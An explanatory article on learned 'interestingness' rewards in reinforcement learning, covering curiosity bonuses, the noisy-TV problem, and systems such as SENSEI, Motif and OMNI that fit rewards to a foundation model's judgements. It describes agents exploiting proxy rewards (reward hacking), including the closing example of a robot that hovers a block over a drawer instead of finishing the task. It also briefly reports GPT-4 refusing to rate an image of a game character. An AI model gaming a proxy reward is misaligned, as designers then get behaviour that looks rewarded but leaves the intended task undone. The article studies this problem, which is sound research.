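# Learned interestingness rewards as proxies: when a model's judgement of novelty diverges from the intended task

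## Why designers ask a model what is interesting

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. For some programs, part of the reward now comes from a second AI system, a large model trained on human writing and pictures, which designers have asked to judge which situations are interesting. Designers do this when the reward for doing the job comes too rarely to learn from, or when they deliberately withhold it so that the program learns general skills first. The reward for interesting situations is then a proxy for doing the job. But the situations the model rates as interesting may not be the ones the job requires, so a program that collects as much of this reward as it can may leave the job undone.

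### When the reward almost never comes

Researchers call the learning program the agent and everything outside it the environment, a usage that *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes over from the standard textbook. At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, for instance the position of a robot arm and of the things on the table in front of it. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward, which is just a number. Its policy, written $\pi$, is its rule for acting: given what the agent observes, how probable is each action? Training looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. As Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, set it out, that is the policy with the highest average value of

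$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and the average runs over everything that chance might do. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is worth a little over a third of the same reward now.

The task reward, often called the extrinsic reward in the literature, measures whether the agent did what the designer intended. It might be 1 for opening a chest and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is hard to misread, but it is almost always 0. Suppose the chest opens only after 20 correct moves in a row, with four moves to choose from at each step. An agent that moves at random will open it about once in a trillion attempts. Until then every attempt scores 0, so training has no basis for preferring one policy to another. The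 survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) calls such environments almost impossible to solve by undirected exploration.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a nine-room maze, in the room farthest from the goal. The agent could step forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. With that reward alone, it never found the goal in any trial. The best-known example of this problem is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) noted in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that most published agents averaged a score close to zero on the game.

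A designer could write a denser reward by hand, such as a few points for each step closer to the goal, but such rewards are hard to write well. In a maze, for example, a step closer to the goal often leads into a dead end.

The more general remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent gets for exploring, whatever the task. The total at each step becomes

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{e}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{i}},$$

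where the first term is the task reward, the second is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ sets how much exploring counts. If the designer withholds the task reward, only the second term is left. In the nine-room maze, adding a reward for surprise typically got the agent to the goal every time. In Montezuma's Revenge, a bonus for rarely seen screens took the agent of Bellemare and colleagues through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames of play. So the idea works, at least sometimes. The trouble is in choosing $r_t^{\text{i}}$.

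### Hand-written measures of curiosity

The simplest choice is to reward the agent for going where it has seldom been. If $N(x,a)$ counts how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $x$, the bonus is $\beta N(x,a)^{-1/2}$, so the fourth visit earns half of what the first did and the hundredth a tenth. In a small world this comes with mathematical guarantees. In a large one the agent almost never sees exactly the same screen twice, and the count is useless because it is nearly always zero. Bellemare and colleagues got round this with a pseudo-count. A statistical model gives the screen a probability $\rho$ before the agent sees it and $\rho'$ after seeing it once more, and

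$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If one more look barely moves the probability, the model has in effect seen many such screens before, and the pseudo-count is high.

Designers can instead reward surprise. The agent trains a model $f$ alongside its policy to predict the next state, and the reward is the prediction error, $\|f(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\|^2$. Familiar places become predictable and stop yielding reward. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments with a version of this reward and no task reward. In the better of their two main set-ups, the agent got a higher game score than a random player in 75% of the Atari games.

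Their explanation for why seeking surprise earns points is that game designers place new sights along the path to winning. In Breakout, hitting bricks scores points and also makes the pattern of bricks more complicated, so the next moments are harder to predict. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, surprise and score were not linked in this way, and the agent could do worse than random play. Surprise was a proxy, a measurable quantity that one optimises in place of what one wants, and how good a proxy it was depended on the game's designers.

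The proxy fails when the environment contains something random. The usual example is a television showing static. The next frame is always unpredictable, so the prediction error never falls and the agent keeps being rewarded for watching. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this "noisy TV" problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 1991, which makes it almost as old as the idea of rewarding surprise. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four sources of prediction error: too few examples, true randomness, a model too limited to fit the facts, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first is a reason to explore, but the reward combines all four.

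Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by putting a television in their maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents eventually reached the goal reliably. The static provides curiosity reward indefinitely, but it doesn't always outweigh a task reward.

Without a task reward the damage can be total. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, used a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in the left half shows a fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels; each cell in the right half shows a fresh random picture on every visit. They then measured how well the agent's model had learned the left half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs. An agent that wandered at random finished with an error of 2.35. The agent that earned reward for prediction error finished at 7.11, and a model that guessed grey for every pixel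 would have scored 7.07. It had learned essentially nothing. Visit counts came out at 5.59, also far worse than wandering. (The grid has no inner walls, which flatters a random walk.)

The reward itself can cause these problems, even when an agent maximises it perfectly. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) set learning aside and ask which policies maximise each reward exactly. In their example, a machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. The agent's first action is either to inspect the machine or to play with a display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently turns off the display. Playing with the display produces more random digits and colours, whose odds the agent already knows. Under the prediction-error rewards they analyse, every optimal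 policy skips the inspection, at any discount factor. Under their count-based reward, the same is true for every run of 64 steps or more.

Two further measures try to separate ignorance from noise. The first trains several predictive models on the same experience and rewards the agent where they disagree:

$$r_t^{\text{i}} = \operatorname{Var}_i\left[f_i(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) introduced this form of what the report calls an uncertainty reward. The models' disagreement stays high in unexplored places. On static, they all eventually predict the same average picture, so their disagreement fades, though this can take a while. Hou and colleagues tested the reward on a simulated car in a valley and added an action that froze the car and returned random readings. The share of possible situations that the agent visited fell from 91% to 61%.

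The other measure is learning progress. If $e_n(A)$ is the agent's error on an event $A$ and $e_{n+1}(A)$ is its error after one more observation, the reward is $e_n(A)-e_{n+1}(A)$. Static gives no reward on average, because the agent can't get better at predicting it. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a robot that chose the physical experiments that most improved its predictions. In the valley test, Hou and colleagues' version dropped only from 76.5% to 67%. With five runs and a spread of nearly 15 points, its lead over disagreement under noise is uncertain, but the smaller drop fits the theory.

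Learning progress is hard to estimate. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the plain one-step version ended at 2.94, still worse than wandering, because a single observation gives a very noisy estimate of progress. Their own variant trains a second network to estimate the error that learning cannot remove, subtracts it, and lowers the figure to 1.86. Better estimation therefore seems able to control the noisy TV problem, at least in small test worlds.

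Better estimation does not stop an agent from pursuing trivial novelty. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that endlessly rearranges knives and forks into slightly new configurations. Each arrangement is new and learnable, so the agent keeps making a little progress, and a noise filter won't catch the problem because nothing is random. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a robot that explores a desk by hitting it at various speeds, when a person would have tried the drawer.

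Viteri and colleagues also prove a positive result, which is the best defence of hand-written measures. Suppose an agent considers a finite list of possible worlds and assigns each a probability of being the real one. Then a reward for the total information gained about which world is real always scores a policy higher when it gathers strictly better evidence. This reward measures what it is meant to measure, but it ignores whether anybody needs the information, so it also rewards the agent for learning the resting angle of every fork.

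### Asking a model instead

Zhang and colleagues conclude from this history that designers must express novelty or diversity as a formula before they can reward it, and that agents optimising the formula tend to produce whatever satisfies it, such as a stream of superficially different but trivial results. But people can tell an interesting task from a dull one without being able to define the difference, which the paper illustrates with Justice Potter Stewart's line, "I know it when I see it". People also write constantly about what interests or bores them. A model that has learned from enough of that writing should have absorbed the distinction, so a designer can ask the model instead of writing a formula.

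The model that designers ask is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad, human-made data and suited to many uses. It may be a language model, which handles text, or a vision-language model, which handles both text and images. It acts as a judge when designers ask it which of two states, tasks or ideas is more interesting or novel.

The case against hand-written formulas rests on their poor record, which is persuasive but does not prove that no formula could work. Zhang and colleagues explain that record by Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law also applies to the judge's opinion, which is a proxy for what the designer wants, just as surprise was. Zhang and colleagues concede this. They expect any model to show pathologies once something optimises against it, and they give the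 example of a task generator that learns to produce tasks the judge rates highly until the ratings mean little. They propose correcting the judge continually with fresh human opinions.

There is also some reason to doubt that human interest is the right thing for a model to absorb. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 57 people search for cash prizes in a network of 61 images. Fifty of the images formed a region that moved people around at random and contained no prize. Participants knew that prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs existed. Those who had found only the 2-franc prize kept returning to the random region and showed no sign of tiring over four further rounds. Some who had already found the 4-franc prize kept exploring it too, though they had nothing left to gain. Of the explanations the researchers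 compared, attraction to novelty fitted best. People therefore seem to have the noisy TV problem too. The study doesn't show whether a foundation model inherits it, since what people write about interest may differ a good deal from what they click on.

There is evidence that using a model to judge what is interesting helps agents learn. Zhang and colleagues trained agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The tasks included 15 that the researchers counted as interesting, 90 dull ones (collect two pieces of wood, collect three, and so on) and 1,023 that were out of reach. An agent that practised tasks at random learned 3 of the 15 interesting tasks. An agent that chose tasks by learning progress, here the recent change in its success rate, learned 9, but spent much of its practice on the dull variants. When the language model GPT-3 also screened out tasks it classified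 as boring, the agent learned 14.

That result is weak evidence about Goodhart's law, because GPT-3 only screened a list. The agent earned its reward by completing its current task, and nothing in its training pushed it towards situations that GPT-3 would overrate. That pressure arises when designers fit a reward function to the judging model's answers and use it to reward the agent at every step, as Sancaktar and colleagues do in SENSEI, which builds on an earlier system called Motif. The agent then earns extra reward whenever the judging model overrates a situation.

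## How a model's judgement becomes a reward

A foundation model can pick the more interesting of two pictures, but a reinforcement learning agent needs a numerical reward at every step, and it may take millions or billions of steps. Asking the model about each one would be impractical, so designers ask it a limited number of questions and fit a small, fast reward function to the answers. The agent then receives this function's output, called the interest reward, at each step.

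SENSEI's agent receives images and controls a robot arm or a game character directly. The method does not use ready-made skills or text descriptions of events at any stage.

### From pairs of pictures to a number

One of SENSEI's two test environments is Robodesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk with buttons, two blocks, a ball, a drawer, a sliding cabinet and a bin. Sancaktar and colleagues first collect pictures of things the arm might do there by letting an agent explore for a million steps with Plan2Explore, an existing method that gives only an uncertainty reward. This agent mostly stretches its arm, though it sometimes pushes a block off the desk or slides the cabinet shut. The pictures limit the later stages, because the reward function has little basis for rating a stack of blocks if no picture shows one. The researchers found that SENSEI partly reinforces the trends in this first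 round of exploration.

Next the researchers form 200,000 pairs of pictures and ask GPT-4 which picture in each pair is more interesting. It can also answer "both" or that it has no clue. Since the arm can hide objects from one camera, they ask about each pair twice, from two angles, and keep the pair only if the answers match. This leaves 139,409 pairs, or about 70%. The two angles also went to different versions of GPT-4, so the mismatches in the other 30% reflect a change of model as well as viewpoint. At the prices the researchers give, all the answers cost about $1,200.

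In Robodesk, the researchers filtered the pairs with a hand-built oracle before GPT-4 judged them, so a human definition of interest had already shaped the data. The oracle is a rule that uses the simulator's true state to classify a scene as interesting, for example when an object is moving. The researchers wanted enough contrasts between interesting and dull scenes among the 200,000 pairs. They believe that a larger number of random pairs would make the filtering unnecessary, but they leave that to future work.

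The reward function $R_\psi$ is a small neural network that takes a picture and outputs one number, with $\psi$ standing for its adjustable parameters. SENSEI takes its method of fitting from Motif, which Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues introduced in *MOTIF* (2023). The method treats the two numbers as a prediction of the judge's choice. For pictures $o_1$ and $o_2$, the predicted probability that the judge picks the first is

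$$P_\psi(o_1 \succ o_2)=\frac{e^{R_\psi(o_1)}}{e^{R_\psi(o_1)}+e^{R_\psi(o_2)}}.$$

Training then adjusts $\psi$ to make the judge's actual answers as probable as possible, by minimising the preference loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[y{=}1]\log P_\psi(o_1 \succ o_2)+\mathbb{1}[y{=}2]\log P_\psi(o_2 \succ o_1)+\mathbb{1}[y{=}\varnothing]\,\tfrac12\big(\log P_\psi(o_1 \succ o_2)+\log P_\psi(o_2 \succ o_1)\big)\Big].$$

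Here $y$ is the judge's answer, and $\varnothing$ means no preference. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs.

Suppose the network scores an open drawer 2.0 and an outstretched arm 0.5. The predicted probability that the judge picks the drawer is $e^{2.0}/(e^{2.0}+e^{0.5})$, or 0.82. If the judge picks the drawer, the loss is $-\log 0.82$, about 0.20, and training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the judge picks the arm, the loss is $-\log 0.18$, about 1.70, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient about four and a half times as large. If the judge has no preference, the loss is 0.95, which training can lower by bringing the scores closer.

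The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, so the zero point is arbitrary and designers have to set it afterwards. The judge's choices also don't show how much more interesting one picture is than the other. A gap of 1.5 means the network predicts that the judge will choose the higher-reward picture 82% of the time, but it doesn't measure how much the choice matters. A trivial difference that the judge detects every time can therefore produce a larger gap in reward than an important one that it often misses.

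### Predicting interest and switching to uncertainty

The SENSEI agent learns a world model, a network that compresses what the agent has observed into an internal state and predicts how each action will change that state. The agent can then practise on imagined sequences of events, which uses far fewer resources than acting in the simulator. But $R_\psi$ takes an image as input, and imagined states don't include images. Sancaktar and colleagues therefore train the world model to predict the interest reward directly from its internal state. Generating an image from each state would be slow, and the images could be blurred or contain things that aren't there, while $R_\psi$ learned only from real images.

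The agent thus maximises a prediction of the output of a network that imitates GPT-4's answers, and errors can enter at each stage. If the world model overestimates how interesting a situation is, the agent goes there, $R_\psi$ scores the actual image lower, and the prediction improves. Errors in $R_\psi$ are not corrected in this way, because GPT-4 is not queried once the main exploration begins. If $R_\psi$ overrates a situation, each visit reinforces the world model's prediction of the same inflated reward.

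The researchers don't let the agent pursue interest alone, since it can then settle at an interesting place and stop exploring. They add the uncertainty reward and change the balance between the two according to where the agent is:

$$r_t = a\,I_t + b\,U_t,\qquad (a,b)=\begin{cases}(a_{\text{low}},\,b_{\text{low}}) & \text{when } I_t<Q_k,\\[2pt] (a_{\text{high}},\,b_{\text{high}}) & \text{when } I_t\ge Q_k.\end{cases}$$

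In this formula $I_t$ is the predicted interest reward, $U_t$ is the uncertainty reward, and both pairs of weights are fixed in advance. The threshold $Q_k$ is a quantile of predicted interest, estimated as a moving average over training batches. In the main Robodesk runs $k$ is 0.75, so roughly the most interesting quarter of the agent's experience lies above the threshold. In MiniHack, the second test environment, which is a set of small dungeon puzzles, the top tenth does. Because the threshold is relative, it rises as the agent gets better at finding interesting states.

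In Robodesk, only interest counts below the threshold ($a_{\text{low}}=1$, $b_{\text{low}}=0$). Above it, uncertainty has full weight and interest has a tenth ($a_{\text{high}}=0.1$, $b_{\text{high}}=1$). A state with a predicted interest of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.3 is therefore worth 1.0 just below the threshold and 0.4 just above it. Once the agent has nothing left to learn there, the value above the threshold drops to 0.1. An interesting state that the agent already understands is then worth less than a slightly less interesting one below the threshold, which gives the agent a reason to try something new with the drawer instead of just looking at it.

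The switch seems to improve results. Sancaktar and colleagues also tried six fixed mixtures of the two rewards in Robodesk, and none consistently did as well. When interest had a large fixed weight, the agent mostly handled the drawer, the buttons and one of the blocks. With switching, all four settings they tried did at least as well as Plan2Explore. These comparisons used three runs each, which is enough to notice a collapse but not to rank settings with similar results.

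### What the prompt counts as interesting

In the Robodesk prompt, the researchers tell GPT-4 that a picture is interesting if the robot is holding an object in its gripper, pushing an object or a button, opening the drawer or otherwise interacting with things on the desk, or if the objects are in an unusual arrangement such as a stack. An arm that is retracted far from the desk, or that stretches without touching anything, is a sign of a dull picture.

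This closely matches the benchmark's own tasks, which include opening the drawer, pushing buttons, and lifting and stacking blocks. The last part also describes Plan2Explore's main behaviour and labels it dull. With this prompt, GPT-4 mostly has to recognise what is in a picture and compare it with a list. Its success is weak evidence that it has learned a human sense of what is interesting, since the researchers supplied most of that sense themselves.

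They therefore tested a second version, SENSEI General, in which GPT-4 writes its own description. They showed it one image of the desk and asked it to describe the environment, identify the agent, and explain which behaviours would be useful and interesting to explore. Its answer included grasping and moving objects, pressing buttons to see the effects, and stacking, but did not mention the drawer or the cabinet. The researchers generated this answer once and placed it before every comparison, then asked which of two pictures was more interesting in light of it. Each comparison cost $0.004, twice the price of the shorter prompt with the same model.

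Agents trained with the general prompt touched the relevant objects roughly as often as agents trained with the specialised one, and more often overall than agents trained with Plan2Explore or with random network distillation, a prediction-error reward. In three example episodes, the two reward functions rose at the same moments, including when the drawer opened, although GPT-4's description had left the drawer out. A model can apparently judge what is interesting on a desk full of objects well enough to be usable, without the researchers' checklist. But both prompts were used with the same dataset, so the general one probably also benefited from the filtering with the hand-built oracle. A robot at a desk is also an easy case, because almost anyone would guess that the robot is meant to handle the objects.

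The MiniHack prompt also includes hints that finding items, collecting them and exploring rooms are crucial to success. GPT-4 has to choose which of two game states is more "interesting and useful". The researchers also had to change the game to suit GPT-4. It sometimes refused to rate images of the default character, perhaps because the character's horned helmet looked demonic, so they replaced the character with a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt. GPT-4 also sometimes mistook the entrance staircase for the exit. They redrew the entrance as ordinary floor, because the agent might otherwise have been rewarded for staying where it started.

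None of this shows that the judge agrees with people. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) notes that researchers who use a foundation model to decide what should interest an agent don't compare the model's judgements with people's choices. This also applies to SENSEI, which compares the judgements with the researchers' own rule.

### Motif's reward from game messages

Klissarov and colleagues built Motif for NetHack, a game in which the player descends through a randomly generated dungeon. On 10% to 20% of screens, the game prints a short message, such as "The door opens." They treated these messages as captions so that a language model could judge events without seeing the screen. They gathered about ten million observations from agents at various stages of training, drew 500,000 pairs, and had the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 compare the messages in each pair.

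Strictly speaking, the researchers asked the model about progress. In their default prompt, they told it to prefer agents that maximise the game score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. A second prompt leaves out this hint and relies on the model's existing knowledge of NetHack. Under the default prompt, the highest-rated messages include those about doors opening, boulders moving out of the way and hidden passages being found. These events often come before something valuable, though they have no value in themselves. The researchers also noticed that the model tends to rate longer messages higher, a bias unrelated to the game.

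After fitting a function $r_\phi$ with the preference loss, they shift and scale its output so that it averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For a message $m$, the agent then earns

$$r_{\text{int}}(m)=\mathbb{1}\big[r_\phi(m)\ge\epsilon\big]\cdot\frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^{3}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the median rating and $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode.

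The threshold $\epsilon$ sets the reward to zero for every message rated in the bottom half. Klissarov and colleagues use it to reduce noise, since a mediocre rating may reflect the judge's errors more than the game. But some of the lowest-rated messages report the player kicking a kitten or preparing to attack a peaceful character. These earn zero, the same as an uneventful step, so the agent receives no penalty for things the judge rated as bad.

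Dividing by $N(m)^3$ prevents the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. The second appearance of a message earns an eighth as much as the first, and the third a twenty-seventh. Since $1+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{27}+\dots$ adds up to about 1.2, an agent that repeats one message forever gains at most about 20% more than an agent that triggers it once. But the count applies only to identical wording. "3 gold pieces" and "4 gold pieces" count as separate messages, so the formula gives much weaker protection against trivial variations. SENSEI has images and no captions to count, so it relies on its uncertainty reward to discourage repetition.

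A visit count can matter a great deal even when no model judges anything. In *Fostering Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning with Pretrained Foundation Models*, Andres and Del Ser (2024) used CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers reflecting its content. Their agent earned reward for how much those numbers changed from one step to the next, divided by the square root of the number of visits in the episode. In a maze of twelve rooms, it learned the best policy in 4.06 million steps, compared with 25.32 million without the division. In one other maze, where the agent had to get past obstacles, removing the count made almost no difference.

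Motif's ten million observations came from agents trained for a billion steps on the game score, so the method assumes a workable reward already exists, even though an interest reward is supposed to replace one. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement with a system called ONI. While the agent plays, a small Llama model on a separate computer labels the messages the agent is producing. Over two billion steps, it labelled about 810,000 messages, roughly 0.04% of the observations.

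Researchers compared three ways of turning a model's labels into rewards. The simplest stores the labels in a table and gives a reward of 1 whenever a message labelled helpful appears again. The second trains a classifier on the labels, so that similar messages are rewarded too. The third ranks pairs of messages, as Motif does. The classifier matched Motif on all but one task. Ranking did not significantly improve on the classifier, perhaps because the tasks covered only the early part of the game, where few different messages occur. When the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, the table's results fell sharply but the classifier's did not.

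Labelling during training has an advantage over asking for every label in advance, as SENSEI and Motif do, because the judge can rate new messages when the agent reaches a part of the game that earlier players never saw. It doesn't help when the judge rates a message too highly, because the wrong label goes into the table and the agent keeps earning reward from it.

### Choosing tasks instead of rewarding states

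In OMNI, the agent earns its reward by completing tasks, and a language model's judgement affects only which task comes next. Each task starts with a weight based on learning progress. The language model receives a list of tasks that the agent already does well and another list to rate. Zhang and colleagues multiply the weight of every task that the model rates as boring by 0.001, then divide each weight by the sum of all the weights to get the probability of choosing that task.

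The factor of 0.001 almost excludes tasks judged dull. If the agent were progressing equally fast on OMNI's 15 interesting tasks and its 90 dull ones, the dull tasks would take up 86% of its practice without the judge, and 0.6% with a judge that classified every task correctly.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) drops the fixed list of tasks. A language model reads descriptions of related tasks that agents have already solved or failed, and proposes a new one in plain English. Another model call turns the proposal into a program that contains the simulated world, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. If the program doesn't run, the model gets up to five tries to repair it. A judge then compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the system discards it if the judge finds it uninteresting. Otherwise, an agent trains on the task and a success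 detector checks the result. The judge is useful because the model that proposes tasks sees only a small part of the archive, and because models are often better at evaluating ideas than at producing good ones.

The judge's errors matter more when the agent earns reward directly from the judgement. The interest reward for a state $s$ is $R(s)=V(s)+e(s)$, where $V(s)$ is what the designer would want to reward and $e(s)$ is the judge's error. The agent searches for behaviour with the highest total $R$, so error counts as much as real value. When it reaches an overrated state, training makes the actions that led there more likely. The agent repeats this search over millions of steps and can reach states that are not in the judge's data.

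The judge also tends to overrate its top choice by more when there are more options. If all the options have equal real value and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, it will overrate the top choice of ten by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the top choice of a million by about 4.9. An agent searches less thoroughly than this, and nearby states tend to share errors, but more searching still makes the agent more likely to find the judge's largest mistakes.

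In OMNI, by contrast, if the language model wrongly rates "collect seven pieces of wood" as interesting, the agent wastes time practising it. The agent earns its reward only by completing the task and can't add tasks to the list, so it gains nothing from making its surroundings look interesting. The opposite mistake may be worse under this design. If the model wrongly rates a valuable task as boring, the agent hardly ever practises it unless a later rating reverses the decision. In SENSEI, the uncertainty reward might still lead the agent to something the judge had underrated.

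OMNI-EPIC falls somewhere in between. Its agents can't exploit the interest judge, but they maximise reward code that a model wrote, and that code may not accurately measure success at the task described in English. The task-writing model isn't trained to satisfy the judge, but the tasks that pass become examples for later proposals, so a bias in the judge could slowly spread through the archive.

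Designers who reward the agent directly can limit the damage by gradually reducing the reward's weight during training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding an intrinsic reward changes the problem the agent is solving, and that a reward which never fades can pull the final policy away from the best one. Sancaktar and colleagues go further in their MiniHack tests by keeping the world model from the exploration phase and using it to train a new policy on the task reward. GPT-4's errors can still affect what the world model has learned about, but the new policy's reward doesn't depend on them.

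### Changes to the design in 2025 and 2026

Some recent systems keep a model's judgement as part of the reward. *Curriculum-Based Multi-Tier Semantic Exploration via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents to search unfamiliar surroundings for objects, using a training curriculum and a layered reward function that includes a vision-language model. Other systems ask the model a narrower question than how interesting something is.

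*CDE* (2025) uses a model to locate the relevant object, without having it rate anything. In one version of this robot-arm system, a vision-language model outlines the object in the camera image. The agent learns to reproduce the outline, and its error, limited to between 0 and 1, becomes its intrinsic reward. The error should be larger in unfamiliar situations, so the agent looks for new views of the object. An outline that changes erratically could still mislead the agent, because it is hard to reproduce and would keep producing reward.

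*From Views to Worlds* (2026) trains small vision-language models to explore a three-dimensional scene and answer questions about it. Before reinforcement learning starts, a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, lists the exploration actions it would prefer for each question, and these lists guide the rewards for individual steps. The small model also earns a reward for a correct final answer. An action that is interesting but irrelevant to the question should therefore earn little, if the larger model has understood the question. This method only works when the designer already knows the task, so it doesn't allow the broad, task-free exploration that SENSEI was built for.

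Two systems from 2026 return to curiosity generated by the agent or a companion model, without an interest judge. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on open-ended discovery problems while they work on them. Training on the task score alone can abandon a promising direction too early, so *CURIO* adds a curiosity signal from a learned world model. Averaged over three runs, this beat the same training without curiosity on five of six mathematical problems, and the models' programs varied more in structure.

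*WHAT YOU THINK IS WHAT YOU SEE* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents GLANCE, in which the agent is a vision-language model. Before acting, the agent describes in words what it expects to see. A small network called a projector translates the internal representation of that prediction into the same form as the encoded image that follows, and the mismatch between the two is the intrinsic reward. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, GLANCE had a success rate of 74%, compared with 61% for a comparable method without curiosity. Task rewards were sparse for both. The average across five kinds of task rose from 0.76 to 0.80.

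GLANCE has no judge whose errors the agent could exploit, but it brings back the difficulties of rewarding surprise. Li and colleagues found that the projector learned superficial matches too quickly, so the reward vanished while much of the environment was still unexplored, a problem they call "curiosity drain". They therefore reset the projector to random values whenever its error stops changing, while keeping what the agent's visual system has learned. Familiar scenes then become surprising again and the agent re-examines them. The researchers want this because the agent's improved vision may pick up details it missed. But some of the renewed reward comes only from the reset, and the agent earns that part even if it has nothing left to learn from the scene.

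## What it means for the reward to diverge from the task

Several substitutions separate the designer's intended task from the reward an agent receives. The designer replaces the task with what people would find interesting, uses a foundation model's answers in place of people's opinions, and fits a small network to approximate those answers. In SENSEI, the agent also maximises its own prediction of that network's output. Each substitution can introduce an error, and fixing one error may not fix the others.

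### Where the errors enter

The relevance gap is the difference between the task and what people find interesting. An agent can finish a task without doing anything that looks interesting. One task in Robodesk is to slide a cabinet fully open, and the agent that Sancaktar and colleagues trained on the uncertainty reward alone did this very often, simply by stretching its arm, which is close to the behaviour their prompt describes as dull. Interesting behaviour can also fail to finish a task, as when an agent keeps moving the drawer back and forth without ever opening it fully. A better judge can't close this gap, because even if its ratings matched people's for every picture, the designer would still be rewarding interest rather than completion of the task.

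A judging error is a difference between what people would find interesting and what the judge picks. GPT-4's confusion of the entrance and exit staircases was one. Other errors come from what the picture leaves out. The researchers moved Robodesk's camera to the side so that the arm would hide fewer objects, but this made it harder to see the lights that come on when the robot presses a button. A judge looking at those pictures can hardly give credit for the effect of a button press. When the researchers used answers from the right-hand camera only, their agents handled the drawer less, and the ball and blocks more. The drawer is easier to see from the left, while the ball and blocks mostly start on the right. (The single-camera version also kept all 200,000 pairs, so the viewpoint may not explain the whole difference.)

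The fitted network can also misrepresent a judge that makes no mistakes. Sancaktar and colleagues came close to isolating this fitting error when they replaced GPT-4 with their hand-built oracle and fitted the reward to two collections of pictures. With pictures from Plan2Explore, the agent concentrated on the sliding cabinet and the upright block, much as Plan2Explore had. The agent turned more to the ball, the flat block and the drawer when the pictures came from an explorer that knew the objects' exact positions and had handled them in more complex ways. The same rule had labelled both collections, so the difference probably came from what the network had a chance to learn.

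Finally, a forecasting error is a difference between the reward network's output and the agent's prediction of it. In Robodesk, the reward network receives a 224 by 224 pixel image, but the agent's world model receives the same scene at 64 by 64, about a twelfth as many pixels. If a gripper holding a block looks the same as a gripper beside one at the lower resolution, the agent can at best predict an average of the two rewards. The researchers also prevent the reward predictions from shaping the world model's internal state, because they want the model to suit any task. Training therefore doesn't specifically push the world model to keep the details that the reward depends on.

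Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, combine all such errors in one quantity, the proxy gap:

$$\Delta = r^\star-\tilde r,$$

where $r^\star$ is the reward the designer really wants to maximise and $\tilde r$ is the one the system actually maximises. They describe AI feedback as a compression of another model's approximation of human values, so the reward inherits that model's blind spots.

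The errors can cancel each other out. If a judge rated half-finished work as less interesting than people do, it would be a worse model of human interest, but its reward might be closer to the task. A judge's agreement with people is therefore an imperfect measure of its usefulness.

### Five policies for one robot

An invented example shows how much damage the relevance gap can do by itself. A robot's task is to put a block in a drawer and shut the drawer. Assume that the judge, the fitted network and the agent's predictions all match human interest exactly. The designer considers five policies:

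| Policy | Average interest reward per step | Task success |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: keeps its arm folded | 1 | 0% |
| B: sweeps its arm across the desk | 2 | 10% |
| C: carries the block to the drawer but often drops it | 4 | 40% |
| D: puts the block in the drawer and shuts it | 5 | 90% |
| E: holds the block over the open drawer until time runs out | 8 | 0% |

Policy D earns only 5 because the robot spends the rest of the attempt in front of a tidy desk with a shut drawer, which is dull to look at. Policy E instead stays at the most interesting moment.

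A designer who saw only A to D would find a correlation of 0.95 between interest and success, and might reasonably conclude that interest is an excellent proxy. With E included, the correlation drops to 0.17. An agent that maximises the interest reward chooses E and never completes the task.

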